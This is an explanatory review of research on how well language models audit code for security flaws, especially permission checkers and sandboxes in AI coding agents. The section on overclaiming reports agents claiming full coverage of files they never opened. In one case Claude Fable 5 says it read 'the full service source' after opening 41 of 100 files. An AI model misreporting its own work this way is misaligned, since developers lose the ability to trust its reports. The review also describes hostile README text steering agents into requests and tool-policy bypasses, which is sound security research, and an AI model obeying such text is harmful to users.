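*AgentLens* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used 20 published vulnerabilities in one version of OpenClaw as its entire ground truth. All were reproducible on Linux and had clear consequences, such as letting an attacker run code or gain privileges. The researchers kept only one report per root cause. Claude Opus 4.6 then looked for flaws on its own in three separate runs. It found none of the 20 in one run and 2 in each of the others, for a combined total of at most 4.

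This is far below what Sonnet 4.6 achieved on Kwon's short files, and the size of the program is a likely reason. Lv and colleagues do not list the 20 flaws, so the number in the approval engine or the sandbox is unknown.

The same model found 15 of the 20, with no false reports, inside the system that Lv and colleagues built. The system first maps the agent's components, the calls between them and the existing safeguards. It then marks weak points on this map, using published reports about similar components and a scan by Claude Code with ten sets of instructions. Next, it traces paths from places where an outsider can supply text to operations that could do harm, writes a test for each path, and runs the agent to check whether a violation happens. Lv and colleagues removed parts of this procedure one at a time in tests on Aider, another coding agent, and each removal reduced the number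 of confirmed flaws.

The comparison between the model alone and the full system is uneven. The system has vulnerability reports, detailed instructions and the ability to run the program, while the paper does not describe the prompt used for the model alone. The flaws were also public, so the model may have seen some of them in training, which would make a result of 0 to 2 look worse. Still, the comparison shows that the low score was not a fixed limit of Opus 4.6.

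"No false reports" also depends on what counts as a flaw. Lv and colleagues found that hostile text in a project can lead Aider to fetch an address inside a private network. Aider asks the user to confirm the request but never checks where the address leads. The finding received an official vulnerability number, but it might not count as a vulnerability under the reasoning Anthropic applied to GhostApproval, because the user approves the request. Other numbered findings come from agents that followed malicious instructions in a README file, and the Pwn2Own rules would probably exclude some of those.

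Lv and colleagues also ran their system on five other agents, including Cline and Roo Code, and confirmed 44 flaws. Recall can't be calculated because the total number of flaws in these agents is unknown. In five repeats on Aider, the system confirmed 7 or 8 flaws each time, but every run used the same map of weak points, and a new map might have marked different ones.

*VIPER-MCP* (2026) provides the closest comparison for servers that give agents their tools. It ran three scanners on 260 of these servers, using GPT-5.4 for every component that needed a model. One scanner often treated a tool's ordinary ability to read files or start processes as evidence of compromise. Another, Cisco's AI Defense, assessed tools by their descriptions and flagged powerful but legitimate ones. It didn't analyze the code that passes a tool's arguments to a dangerous operation, so it missed flaws there.

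### Why a procedure helped in some tests

Kwon's protocol brought no gain, while Lv and colleagues' procedure brought a large one, partly because they ran the code. But direction can also greatly improve reviews based on reading alone, as the work on web applications shows. In those applications, a server has to decide whether a user may act on a record, much as a permission checker has to decide whether an agent may act on a file.

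Duarte and colleagues let an agent search whole applications for access-control flaws without further guidance, and it found 3 of the 30. They then had the same model check each application one route at a time (a route is an address where the application accepts a certain kind of request). For each route, the model had to state what the code was meant to guarantee and then construct a request that would break the guarantee. It found 19 flaws this way. When they tested the two changes separately, they traced the higher recall to working route by route. Stating the guarantees cut the number of reports by a third without losing any of the flaws.

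The applications had a median of about 151,000 lines and 220 routes, so an agent choosing for itself what to read can leave code unread. It would leave almost nothing unread in a 170-line file. Kwon's protocol lists topics to consider, while Duarte and colleagues make sure the model checks every route. This difference would explain why structure helped in one case and not in the other, although nobody has tried both kinds on the same code. Auditing a whole agent is more like reviewing one of the large applications. An auditor could take the agent's tools one by one, as Duarte and colleagues did with routes, and trace each from the model's request to the operation it performs.

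Duarte and colleagues also report precision and results on repaired code, which Kwon leaves out. They ran their system on the repaired version of each application and gave credit only if it reported the flaw before the repair and not after, which lowered the score from 19 to 17. Precision was lower, with a language model confirming 51% of the findings.

### Checks that only look right

Even a model that reads the right code can mistake a faulty permission check for a sound one. *Suspected Until Inspected* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from a popular business-intelligence platform. Users of the platform can delete personal access tokens, which are credentials that let programs log in on someone's behalf. Before deleting a token, the code calls a permission library to check whether the caller may delete a token with a given owner. But the code names the caller as the owner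 instead of looking up whose token it is. The check therefore passes for everybody, and any user who learns the identifier of another user's token can delete it.

The model that Yang and colleagues used reported no flaw in this code. When they asked it whether anything restricted the deletion, it cited the check. The check uses the proper library, specifies the proper action and stops the request if permission is denied, so the only sign of the flaw is where one value comes from.

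Reviewers can easily make the same mistake with permission code for agents, and GhostApproval is an example. A reviewer who sees that the code prompts the user, names the file clearly and refuses the action on "no" could reasonably accept it without checking that the file named on the screen is always the file on disk.

Yang and colleagues' remedy lets the model flag code as possibly unprotected but not clear it. The model lists the places where the code accesses stored data and may cite checks that protect them. A separate program then traces where each value in a cited check comes from, and a place is cleared only if the program confirms the check. On 69 pairs of vulnerable and repaired code, the system flagged 85.2% of the vulnerable versions, compared with 46.7% for the same model alone. The researchers also gave the system 2,926 invented claims about checks, and none led it to clear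 code they knew to be unprotected. The system can still miss an access that the model doesn't list.

At Airbnb, Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth*, saw reviews fail in a similar way on production code. They used flaws that the company had confirmed and fixed, many of them in authorisation. Each model reviewed the code change that had introduced a flaw, in 40 cases, or a full repository that still contained one, in 49 cases:

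| Model | Found in the code change | Found in the repository |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 52.5% | 61.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.5% | 71.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.5% | 36.7% |

These are single runs, and GPT-5.5 also served as the judge, so small gaps between models mean little. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri do not score authorisation flaws separately. The repository figures are somewhat inflated because the prompt named the files to audit, whereas an auditor of an unfamiliar agent would have to find them first.

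Records of the runs show how some flaws were missed. Sonnet 4.6 would notice suspicious code, find an authorisation check on a neighbouring function, and stop without verifying that the check covered the suspicious code too. In another case, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 both read code that bypassed authorisation. Sonnet 4.6 called it an unconventional way of coding, while GPT-5.5 concluded that anyone could trigger a privileged operation without logging in.

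When GPT-5.5 or Sonnet 4.6 missed the known flaw in a code change, it reported no flaws at all in 74% of cases, and Opus 4.7 did so in 90%. The prompt encouraged this by telling the models to leave out doubtful findings. But in 12 of its 40 reviews, Opus 4.7 returned an empty report without opening any file beyond the change. Most of the changes in those reviews were small, such as a new setting or one altered parameter, and Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri note that authorisation flaws often enter through changes like these.

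In the repositories, whenever Sonnet 4.6 missed the known flaw, it still reported other problems, an average of five. In one case, the known flaw exposed private messages through one part of a service, and Sonnet 4.6 instead filed eight reports about missing authorisation checks in five related parts. The test did not measure precision, so those reports may all have been correct, but fixing them all would still have left the messages exposed.

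## Benchmarks of models reviewing whole codebases

Each model in the Airbnb test received a list of the repository files to audit. A developer who wants to check an unfamiliar agent has no such list, so the model has to decide where to look. Repository-scale benchmarks test this search too. Each task uses a version of a real project known to contain a flaw, usually the last version before the fix. The model explores the code with commands that list, search and print files, then submits its findings, and the benchmark compares them with the record of the flaw. The score depends heavily on how much the model is told about the flaw beforehand and on what it must get right to receive credit.

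### One flaw, three reports

Suppose the faulty check on the folder /work is a few lines in a large agent, and three reviewers each file a report on it:

| Report | Right file | Right lines | Right explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complains about error handling elsewhere in the checker's file | yes | no | no |
| Points to the prefix test, but says only that it is slow | yes | yes | no |
| Explains that a neighbouring folder would pass, but points to a function 40 lines further up | yes | no | yes |

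A benchmark that scores by file credits all three reports, while one that scores by line credits only the second, even though that report is useless to the developer. The third would rank highest only if somebody read the explanations. Missing checks are also hard to score because absent code has no line number. The benchmark's record may list the operation that needed a guard, while a reviewer lists the place where the guard should go, and both are reasonable.

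*Vulnerability Localization Benchmark* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) scores agents by comparing the files they name as vulnerable with the files that developers changed to fix the flaw. It covers 500 flaws from public advisories on 290 projects. For each flaw, the agent received only the general class of weakness, such as path traversal (reaching files outside an intended folder), and could run up to 15 terminal commands to search the project.

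The score for each task is F1, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R). If the fix changed three files and the agent names just one of them, P is 1, R is 1/3 and F1 is 0.5. GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting had the highest average F1 of the 27 models, at 0.229. In the runs that Priyanshu and colleagues break down by outcome, GPT-5.5 named exactly the right files in 10% of tasks and at least one right file in 36%. Its score is thus 10%, about 23% or 36%, depending on the scoring rule. In 38.4% of tasks, none of the 27 models named any right file.

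Each agent also searched the repaired version of every project, where the right answer was to name no file. GPT-5.5 named none in 27.9% of projects at its highest setting and 19.2% at its default one. Some of the files it named may contain other real flaws of the same class, so the other answers may not all be false alarms. But GPT-5.5 also named no file in about 16% of the projects that still had the flaw. An empty answer was only a little more common after the repair than before it, so it is weak evidence that the flaw was gone.

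A file score can also reward a model for always reporting something. Antares-3B, a small model trained for this kind of search, scored an F1 of 0.223, nearly matching GPT-5.5, yet it named files in 96.6% of the repaired projects. GPT-5 Nano named no files in 86.8% of the repaired projects but scored 0.024 on the vulnerable ones.

Averaged over all models, F1 fell from 0.598 in projects under 100 kilobytes to 0.058 in those over 10 megabytes. The limit of 15 commands probably accounts for part of this drop, since a real audit of a large codebase would allow many more. Memorization may have raised some scores, because only 21 of the 500 advisories date from 2026 and the models may have seen the others in training. *Discovery or Memorization?* (2026), a benchmark of flaws in running applications, tests for memorization by pairing runs that hide a project's identity with runs that show it.

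### VulnGym and the path to a flaw

Ji, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VulnGym*, score by line and also compare part of the explanation. Their benchmark has 184 advisories on 23 popular open-source projects, all published between November 2025 and April 2026 to reduce the chance that a model had seen them in training. For each flaw, the researchers recorded at least one entry, made up of three parts:

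- The entry point is a place in the code that an outsider can reach, such as the handler for a web request.
- The critical operation is where the flaw takes effect, for example an unsafe operation or a missing check.
- The trace is the ordered list of code locations that lead from one to the other.

Some flaws can be reached in several ways, so the 184 advisories yield 408 entries. Two reviewers checked every entry against the source code, and a third settled disagreements.

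In the main task, the agent receives the project along with the advisory's title and description, and has to locate the flaw they roughly describe. This is much easier than an audit, in which nobody has told the model that a flaw exists.

Ji and colleagues ran three open-weight models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.2 and MiniMax-M3, in each of three harnesses: Claude Code, OpenHands and MiniSWE. They tested these nine combinations only on the hard cases, 46 entries from 31 advisories whose traces have at least nine steps. DeepSeek-V4-Flash in OpenHands did best on all three measures:

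| Measure | What it counts | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory recall | Advisories with at least one entry found | 22.58% |
| Entry recall | Entries whose entry point and critical operation the agent both placed within five lines | 15.22% |
| Trace similarity | How closely the agent's path matches the recorded one | 11.63% |

The first two percentages correspond to 7 of 31 advisories and 7 of 46 entries, neither of which is the whole benchmark. The researchers did not test current Claude or GPT models. One entry changes a score by more than two percentage points, so the ranking of the nine agents depends on a handful of flaws. The choice of harness mattered as much as the choice of model. Switching from OpenHands to Claude Code lowered DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score from 15.22% to 6.52% but raised GLM-5.2's from 4.35% to 8.70%.

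Trace similarity is 1 − (edits / length of the longer path), where "edits" is the number of edits needed to turn the agent's path into the recorded path. If the longer path has ten steps and the agent's path needs four edits, the similarity is 60%. Ji and colleagues define the measure for entries that the agent found. But in their results, trace similarity is below entry recall for every agent that found anything, which suggests that they counted each missed entry as zero. If so, the best agent's paths for the seven entries it found were about 76% similar on average, and its score of 11.63% is low mostly because it found so few flaws.

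A looser rule would have produced higher scores. In 215 of the nine agents' 347 failed attempts, the agent had the right file for at least one end of the path. The scoring is lenient in one respect, since the main task does not penalize agents for adding wrong entries.

Ji and colleagues also gave the agents part of the answer to see where they went wrong. When given the correct entry point, the best agent located 30.23% of the critical operations to within five lines, and no agent found the right file in more than 51.16% of cases. Working backwards from the critical operation was harder, and no agent located more than 18.60% of the entry points correctly. Even when the agents were given both ends, the most accurate path was 36.37% similar to the recorded one. No agent recovered more than 54% of the steps in between, and at most 27% of the steps an agent listed were on the recorded path.

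Agents therefore often fail to explain how a request leads to harm even when they identify where it enters. Part of the gap may come from the annotation, because two competent people could describe the same path with different steps. Ji and colleagues publish no separate score for business-logic flaws, in which the code runs as written but breaks one of the application's own rules, such as who may edit a record. Such flaws make up 131 of the 184 advisories, according to *VulnGym and the Business-Logic Blindspot* (2026), a blog post that cites the project's documentation. They are probably common among the hard cases too.

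No measure in VulnGym requires the agent to explain the flaw correctly. An agent that found both ends of the path and most of the steps between them but misunderstood the flaw would still score well. For a permission check, a developer also needs to know which rule the code breaks, and assessing the agent's answer to that takes a judge who understands the rule.

### Older detectors and their false alarms

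*LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested five research tools built around language models. The tools used GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini, which are now several generations old, so the scores don't show how well current models perform. The study's explanation of why the tools failed is still useful.

Most of the tools look for a source, where data enters the program, and a sink, an operation where that data could do harm. They then determine whether data can travel from the source to the sink without passing a check. Li and colleagues ran the tools on 222 known flaws from eight classes in C, C++ and Java projects. A tool was credited with finding a flaw if it reported the vulnerable point. Average recall was 21.09% for C and C++ and 33.82% for Java.

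These averages combine tools with very different results. RepoAudit found 27 of the 64 flaws in C and C++, while KNighter, the other tool for those languages, found none. IRIS found 19 of 51 path traversal flaws in Java (37%), only three more than CodeQL, a conventional scanner, found in the same code.

To measure false alarms, the researchers ran the tools and two conventional scanners on 24 active projects and checked 385 of the warnings by hand, which took more than 150 hours. They rejected 363 as false alarms. The five tools based on language models averaged false-alarm rates between 93.3% and 100%. The lowest average was 85.3%, for CodeQL on C and C++ code.

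Precision depends partly on how many flaws there are to find. Li and colleagues chose recent versions of well-maintained projects, which may have had few flaws of the tested classes left, and a tool that keeps reporting flaws in such code will mostly be wrong. The same will happen with a permission checker that people have already audited several times, because each round of fixes leaves fewer real flaws. If a model still reports as many false flaws as before, its precision will fall.

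The most common cause of false alarms was following data through too few function calls, which accounted for 136 of the 363. RepoAudit, for example, went three calls deep by default, so it missed checks further along the path. Another 69 came from treating harmless code as a source or a sink. IRIS, for instance, treated a routine that stores a value in a table as a dangerous operation.

When RepoAudit analyzed the text editor Vim, it combined two versions of a function into one sequence of events, although one version is for Windows, the other is for the Haiku operating system, and no build of Vim contains both. Agents that support several operating systems have similar pairs of functions, including in their sandboxes.

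Missed flaws often had the same cause as false alarms. KNighter missed 64 flaws, and another tool, LLMDFA, missed 44. All of KNighter's misses and 42 of LLMDFA's occurred because the tools' lists of sources and sinks did not match the functions the projects actually used. IRIS did better partly because it listed every function before deciding which ones mattered. Agent products also have their own functions for starting commands and writing files, so an auditor would need to identify those before tracing anything.

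### Semgrep's tests in 2025 and 2026

General-purpose coding agents were not much more precise in *Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex* (September 2025), a study by the company behind the Semgrep scanner. Semgrep ran Claude Code with Sonnet 4, and Codex with o4-mini, on 11 open-source web applications with more than 800,000 lines of Python in total, scanning separately for each of six classes of flaw. Its researchers checked all 445 findings by hand and tested most of the access-control findings on the running applications.

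Claude Code reported 46 real flaws at a precision of 14%, and Codex reported 21 at 18%:

| Class of flaw | Claude Code: real / reported | Codex: real / reported |
|---|---|---|
| Access to another user's records | 13 / 59 | 0 / 5 |
| Bypassing login or permission checks | 6 / 58 | 5 / 37 |
| Path traversal | 5 / 36 | 8 / 17 |
| Making the server fetch a forbidden address | 8 / 65 | 8 / 23 |
| Database injection | 2 / 38 | 0 / 5 |
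| Script injection into web pages | 12 / 74 | 0 / 28 |

Claude Code was most precise when reporting access to other users' records (the first row), an access-control problem, but almost four in five of those reports were wrong. Many of the wrong reports looked correct at first, so precision fell considerably once the researchers tested the reports. Results also varied greatly between applications. All 10 of Claude Code's reports of this kind were right in one, and all 7 were wrong in another.

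The prompt may have encouraged false alarms. Whether or not an application had any flaws of the given class, Semgrep told the agent that somebody had already reported several and asked it to find them all. Semgrep could not measure recall, because nobody knew how many flaws the 11 applications contained. Three identical scans of one application for access-control flaws produced 3, 6 and 11 findings, with only partial overlap.

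By June 2026, Semgrep had a set of open-source projects for which its researchers had established the known flaws, so it could measure recall as well. *3.5x more true positives* (2026) reports the results for newer models:

| Reviewer | Precision | Recall | Cost per real finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 with a detailed prompt | 71.4% | 12.6% | $0.77 |
| GPT-5.5 with a detailed prompt | 68.8% | 9.2% | $0.68 |
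| Claude Security, Anthropic's product, with Opus 4.8 | 63.6% | 12.2% | $72.55 |
| Semgrep's product, with Opus 4.8 | 69.4% | 43.5% | $0.62 |

If a set of projects had 100 known flaws, these figures imply that Opus 4.8 with the detailed prompt would file about 18 reports, identify about 13 of the flaws correctly, and miss the other 87. A developer who wants to find some bugs would be happy with that. But someone who read only the reports might think highly of the reviewer, because most of them are correct and they contain no information about the flaws it missed.

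The rise in precision from 14% to about 70% could have causes other than better models. The code was different, and Semgrep had rewritten the prompt to describe typical flaws, list things to skip and suggest a way to investigate. Semgrep says improving the prompt roughly doubled recall. It does not break down the 2026 results by class of flaw, so they do not show how much the models have improved on access control.

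According to Semgrep, a model working alone fails to examine up to 90% of an application's endpoints, the addresses where it accepts requests. Semgrep's product uses static analysis to list them all, then prompts the model about each one. The company was comparing its own product with rivals, so the size of the advantage needs independent confirmation. Missed endpoints are a plausible explanation for it, because Duarte and colleagues also found that working route by route raised recall sharply. Even with the list of endpoints, Semgrep's product missed more than half of the known flaws.

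Neither Opus 4.8 nor GPT-5.5 is the latest model of its family. Kwon tested the later Opus 5.5, but on individual files. Semgrep chose Opus 4.8 because Anthropic's newer general model, Fable 5, switches to it for security tasks.

### How much carries over to permission code

None of these benchmarks reports a separate score for sandboxes or permission checkers, but some of the flaws they include are closely related. The blog post on VulnGym reports 31 advisories on broken authorisation, 23 on missing authorisation, and 20 on ways around the limits placed on AI agents, including sandbox escapes and violations of tool policy. Together these make up 40% of the benchmark. The post reports 38 projects while Ji and colleagues report 23, so its breakdown may describe a different version of the data.

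Vendors and researchers also classify agent flaws using the categories they use for web applications. Tencent Zhuque Lab's *Security Advisories* list one OpenClaw flaw as incorrect authorisation, because the program issued credentials for a role that nobody had approved, and another as an incomplete list of forbidden inputs. Tencent Technical Engineering's *AI Era Vulnerability Benchmark Revamp*, which summarises the VulnGym announcement, counts ways around a tool allowlist as business-logic flaws. It puts business-logic flaws at 41.3% of more than 500 reports from 36 agent projects.

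Whether benchmark results carry over to permission audits depends more on whether the tasks require the same reasoning than on whether they share a label. To review authorisation in a web application or a permission checker, a model has to work out who is asking, what they are asking for, and whether the code compares the right two things. Some errors should carry over too. Four of the five tools that Li and colleagues tested often flagged code as vulnerable although a safeguard on the same path made it safe. An auditor who does not know that a sandbox covers a write could make a similar mistake.

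Inconsistency between similar pieces of code is a weaker clue in permission code, however. A web application may have hundreds of routes, and if 20 similar ones check who owns a record, a route that skips the check stands out. An agent may send every command through a single central checker, so there is nothing to compare it with. Recall could therefore be lower than in web applications, even for a model that understands authorisation well.

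Path handling is also closely related, with a similar reservation. In many path traversal bugs, text from outside reaches a file operation unchecked, and a search from source to sink can find that. The /work example does check the path, but with the wrong check, so a tool that accepts any check as protection would pass it. The 37% that IRIS achieved on path traversal in Java may therefore be too optimistic for code whose purpose is to check paths.

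Neither Semgrep nor Li and colleagues tested a class of flaw that closely resembles parsing disagreements, which were common in *ParseGap*. Their benchmarks therefore offer little guidance on how many of these flaws a model would find.

The most impressive results carry over least to auditing sandboxes and tool permissions. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,507 flaws from 188 projects. Google's fuzzing service had found them by feeding programs malformed input, and they came from C and C++ code, according to *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1* by the security firm depthfirst. In the usual version of the test, the agent receives a description of the flaw and must write an input that triggers it. The best single model at launch, Claude Sonnet 4, succeeded in 17.9% of cases. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos reached 83.1%, and several companies now claim more than 90%.

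A flaw in memory handling often crashes the program when it receives the right input. A crash is a failure under any policy, so a benchmark can confirm it automatically. But a permission checker that wrongly returns "allow" keeps running normally, and recognizing the error requires knowing what the rules were meant to forbid. *Discovery or Memorization?* describes a similar difficulty with business-logic flaws, where confirming a flaw means comparing effects across users, objects and states.

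A permission audit starts without a description of the flaw, and Priyanshu and colleagues note that finding the flaw is a major bottleneck when a benchmark withholds such hints. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026) tests detection, reproduction and repair together, so it is a better guide to unaided discovery than the scores above 80%. However, if the benchmark uses crashes to confirm its flaws, they still differ from permission errors.

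Low scores on whole codebases can also understate how well a model would do in an audit that concentrates on permission code. Much of the difficulty in these tests is finding the relevant code, and a developer can shorten that search by telling the model where the checker, the sandbox profile and the code that launches commands are. When Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri named the files, their models found between 36.7% and 71.4% of the known flaws, compared with 9.2% and 12.6% for the two models that Semgrep gave a detailed prompt. The flaws and the scoring differed, so the gap only roughly indicates how much the search lowers scores. F1 also falls as projects get larger, which suggests that the search makes the task harder.

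Naming the files limits the audit to places where the developer already expects trouble. For example, a model given only Codex's checker could review it perfectly but would still miss that a command matching an allow rule runs outside the sandbox.

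## Repeated scans, partial reviews and false confidence

A report of no problems gives a developer false assurance when the review skipped part of the code or was unlikely to catch its flaws. Reviews by language models are prone to this because the model also describes its own work and may not mention what it skipped.

### Files that the agent never opened

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents skip files and whether they disclose this in their reports. The researchers gave 12 models five review tasks, normally 20 times each, and compared the final reports with logs of the text that had reached the model. One task was a security audit of a billing service with 100 files and four planted defects. Another asked whether a payments service with 221 files was ready for release. One of the payments service's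 defects resembles a faulty permission checker, since the code authorises only the first account in a batch and then processes all of them.

A file counted as opened if the agent saw a single line unique to it. Even by this lenient test, agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of those incomplete reviews, the agent claimed full coverage, and in another 27.5% it did not disclose the gap, although the prompts asked agents to explain how they scoped the review.

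In one run of the security audit, Claude Fable 5 opened 41 of the 100 files, reported that it had read "the full service source", and found none of the four defects. Three of the defects were in files it had never opened. In a release check, GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules". This was true, but compiling a file does not show its contents to the model, and the model never opened 85 of the files.

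All of this material fit in the agents' context windows (the amount of text a model can take in at once). The billing service is 17,381 tokens (the fragments of text that models process), or 3.5% of the smallest context window among the eight proprietary models.

Agents reported a planted defect 83.2% of the time when they had read every line needed to recognise it, and 1.8% of the time when they had not. Runs that falsely claimed full coverage missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for runs that had opened every file.

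Models can miss flaws even in code they have read in full. In one release check, Claude Opus 5 read all the batch-authorisation code but did not report the flaw. In another task, models approved faulty mathematical proofs after restating the wrong step in its correct, familiar form. Smyth and colleagues suggest that the models recognised the argument instead of checking it. A model might similarly read the prefix test for /work as the folder test it resembles.

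Dividing the work improves coverage but doesn't make the reports more honest. In a separate experiment with six models, the researchers required some agents to delegate parts of the review to subagents, which are further instances of the model. The share of planted defects reported rose from 49.9% to 69.6%, but among the reviews that remained incomplete, the share of misleading reports also rose, from 80.7% to 93.8%.

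These rates will not hold for every audit. Smyth and colleagues developed the tasks mainly on Claude Opus, and designed them to make thorough reading tedious because simpler tasks did not reliably produce the behaviour. But the tedium is realistic, since auditing a permission system spread over a hundred files would be similarly tedious.

### Summaries in place of code

During a long audit, an agent can also lose material it did read. When a session approaches the context window's limit, the harness replaces the earlier part with a summary, in a step called compaction. *TraceLab* (2026) found compaction in 4.5% of 2,676 Claude coding sessions and 18.4% of 1,589 Codex sessions. Sessions with at least one compaction averaged 3.7 compactions.

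*Context Compaction Theory* (2026) explains that an agent has to write its summary before it knows what it will need later, and that each further summary can only lose more information. Suppose an agent auditing the /work checker reads the path module first, and its summary records only that the module normalises paths. When the agent reaches the checker, it needs to know whether the module resolves ".." or rewrites paths relative to /work. It can reopen the file, but only if it suspects that the summary is missing something.

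*CompAct-Bench* (2026) reports that a summary can also change the status of the information it keeps. In an audit, an agent might guess that a caller checks the path, and the summary could then state that guess as fact. An agent had already solved the benchmark's tasks without compaction, but agents using the best summariser solved only 68.5% of them.

Summarizing a session can also lose the user's instructions. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) examined 44 real coding sessions and found that summaries kept about 81% of the constraints users had set. The summaries dropped instructions about how to work roughly six times as often as descriptions of what to build. A developer's request to read every file or to check Windows paths separately is an instruction about how to work, so it is more likely to be dropped.

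None of these studies tracked a security audit. Semgrep believes compaction and poor recall of long contexts explain why its three identical scans of one application produced such different findings, but it did not test this. It did see one proposed fix that ignored an authorisation class already in the project. Compaction cannot be the full explanation, since the agents in Smyth and colleagues' tests skipped files that would easily have fitted in the context window.

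### Assumptions about other modules

A reviewer who reads only part of a program has to make assumptions about the rest. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) gives an example from Wasmtime, which runs WebAssembly programs in a sandbox. After a change, one function expected a table's number in one numbering scheme, but an unchanged caller still supplied it in another. The changed lines look correct to a reviewer who assumes that all callers use the same scheme as the function.

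In *Unearned Confidence*, a post by the security vendor Checkmarx, a tester asked Claude Opus 4.6 whether a patch to file uploads in OpenEMR, a medical records system, was sufficient. The model firmly answered no. It dismissed one function as a weak check, although that function allows only file types on an approved list. It also called the protection optional because a setting controls it, but missed that the setting is on by default. The model corrected itself only after the tester pointed out both facts and told it to read all the relevant files.

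Here the wrong assumption caused a false alarm. A model that wrongly assumes a safeguard exists reports nothing, and models seem less inclined to question that assumption. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) had models audit vulnerable and repaired versions of C and C++ functions, with attached notes that appeared to come from a static analysis tool. Some notes falsely claimed that a missing check was present, and others falsely claimed that an existing check was missing.

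The false assurances lowered detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points compared with true notes about the same operations. The false alarms never significantly lowered accuracy, because the models looked for the supposedly missing check and found it. The models could have caught the false assurances the same way, by checking the function they had been given.

Rewording the prompt did not reliably help. Liu and Gao had more success when they verified each note in a separate call and then showed the model which ones were wrong. This raised one model's accuracy under false assurances by 12 points. A second model gained about half as much, and that smaller gain could be chance. In an agent audit, such assurances might come from a code comment, a subagent's report or a compaction summary. The study did not test these, but verifying them in the same way seems sensible.

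### Snyk's five identical scans

In some reviews, the model opens the right files but stops too soon. The clearest example comes from *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (Tal, Kloos and colleagues, 2026), a test of repeatability by the security company Snyk. Three Claude models, two of them at two levels of reasoning effort, scanned each of ten small JavaScript web applications five times with the same prompt, for 250 scans in all.

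The reference was a list of 44 findings from Snyk Code, a static analysis product that the researchers' employer sells. The test therefore measures how closely the models agree with that product. Snyk Code scores 100% by construction, and a real flaw that it missed counts against any model that reports it. Tal and colleagues acknowledge this, and Snyk (2026) plans to add an independent ground truth.

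| Model and effort | Reports outside the reference | Of these, seen in only one scan | Reference findings matched | Of these, matched in all five scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, medium | 5 | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| Opus 4.6, high | 6 | 1 | 26 | 25 |
| Opus 4.7, maximum | 36 | 17 | 35 | 26 |
| Sonnet 4.6, medium | 60 | 37 | 36 | 29 |
| Sonnet 4.6, high | 54 | 25 | 36 | 29 |

Of the 161 reports outside the reference, 80 appeared in only one of five scans, and all but one of those came from Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6. Matches with the reference were much more consistent, with 134 of 158 appearing in all five scans. The scoring explains part of this difference. Two reports outside the reference counted as the same only if their type, file and line agreed, whereas any report of the right type counted as a match with the reference. A model that reported the same flaw a few lines further down in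 another scan would therefore look inconsistent only if the flaw was outside the reference.

A repeated finding isn't necessarily correct, either. All 25 scans of one fixture reported a database injection in code that prints the query but never runs it. Another fixture's 25 scans also all reported a database injection, which Snyk Code had missed and which Tal and colleagues consider probably real. A developer who trusted agreement between scans would have accepted both findings.

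The largest fixture is a to-do application with 381 lines of JavaScript in three files. The best model there, Opus 4.6 at high effort, scored an F1 of only 40.0% in each of five scans. That score is somewhat too low because the probably genuine database injection counted against the model, but the model also missed every path traversal finding in every scan. The application handles attached files in several places, and Tal and colleagues conclude that the model reported some representative problems without listing the other places with the same weakness. They infer this from the model's reports, which do not show why it stopped.

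Semgrep saw something similar with Claude Code's built-in security review command, which Anthropic designed for individual code changes. The command found one flaw across three whole applications, and it often missed problems that the same agent reported when asked about one class of flaw at a time. GitHub's *How to scan for vulnerabilities* describes keeping the search going by having software run the same prompt on each component in turn, much as Duarte and colleagues did with routes.

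Findings that change between scans can also make a team's records inaccurate. Semgrep notes that software for tracking vulnerabilities often treats a finding as fixed if it is absent from the latest scan. If one scan happens to miss a flaw, the software can close the ticket while the flaw is still in the code.

### What a clean report is worth

In a hypothetical example, 300 of 1,000 permission checkers have a serious flaw. A model reviews all 1,000, detecting the flaw in 25% of the flawed checkers and raising a false alarm on 20% of the sound ones. A better model has the same false-alarm rate but detects 80% of the flaws.

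| | First model | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed checkers with a clean report | 225 | 60 |
| Sound checkers with a clean report | 560 | 560 |
| Chance of a flaw after a clean report | 225 / 785 = 29% | 60 / 620 = 10% |

Before the review, the chance of a flaw was 30%. A clean report from the first model lowers it by just over one percentage point, because the model passes flawed checkers (75%) almost as often as sound ones (80%). In general, a clean report multiplies the odds of a flaw by (1 − d) / (1 − f), where d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. If the two rates are equal, the report provides no evidence either way.

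In the benchmark by Priyanshu and colleagues, GPT-5.5 gave empty answers about 16% of the time when the flaw was present and at most 27.9% of the time after it was repaired. At those rates, an empty answer would lower the chance of a flaw from 30% to about 20% at best.

The detection rate must also match the code and the kind of flaw. The rate is close to zero for a flaw in a file that the agent never opened, so the developer's estimate should stay at 30%. A model that detects 80% of injection flaws may detect far fewer parsing disagreements, so its finding no flaws in a command parser is weaker evidence that the parser is sound.

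### Why repetition reaches a ceiling

Running the review again is the obvious remedy for missed flaws. Suppose that a program has 16 flaws, of which the model can never find 3 and finds each of the other 13 with a probability of 40% per scan. These numbers are also illustrative, though in Kwon's experiment 3 of 16 defects did go unmatched under every condition. If the scans are independent, n of them will find 13 × (1 − 0.6ⁿ) flaws on average:

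| Scans | Different flaws found, on average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.2 |
| 2 | 8.3 |
| 3 | 10.2 |
| 5 | 12.0 |
| 10 | 12.9 |

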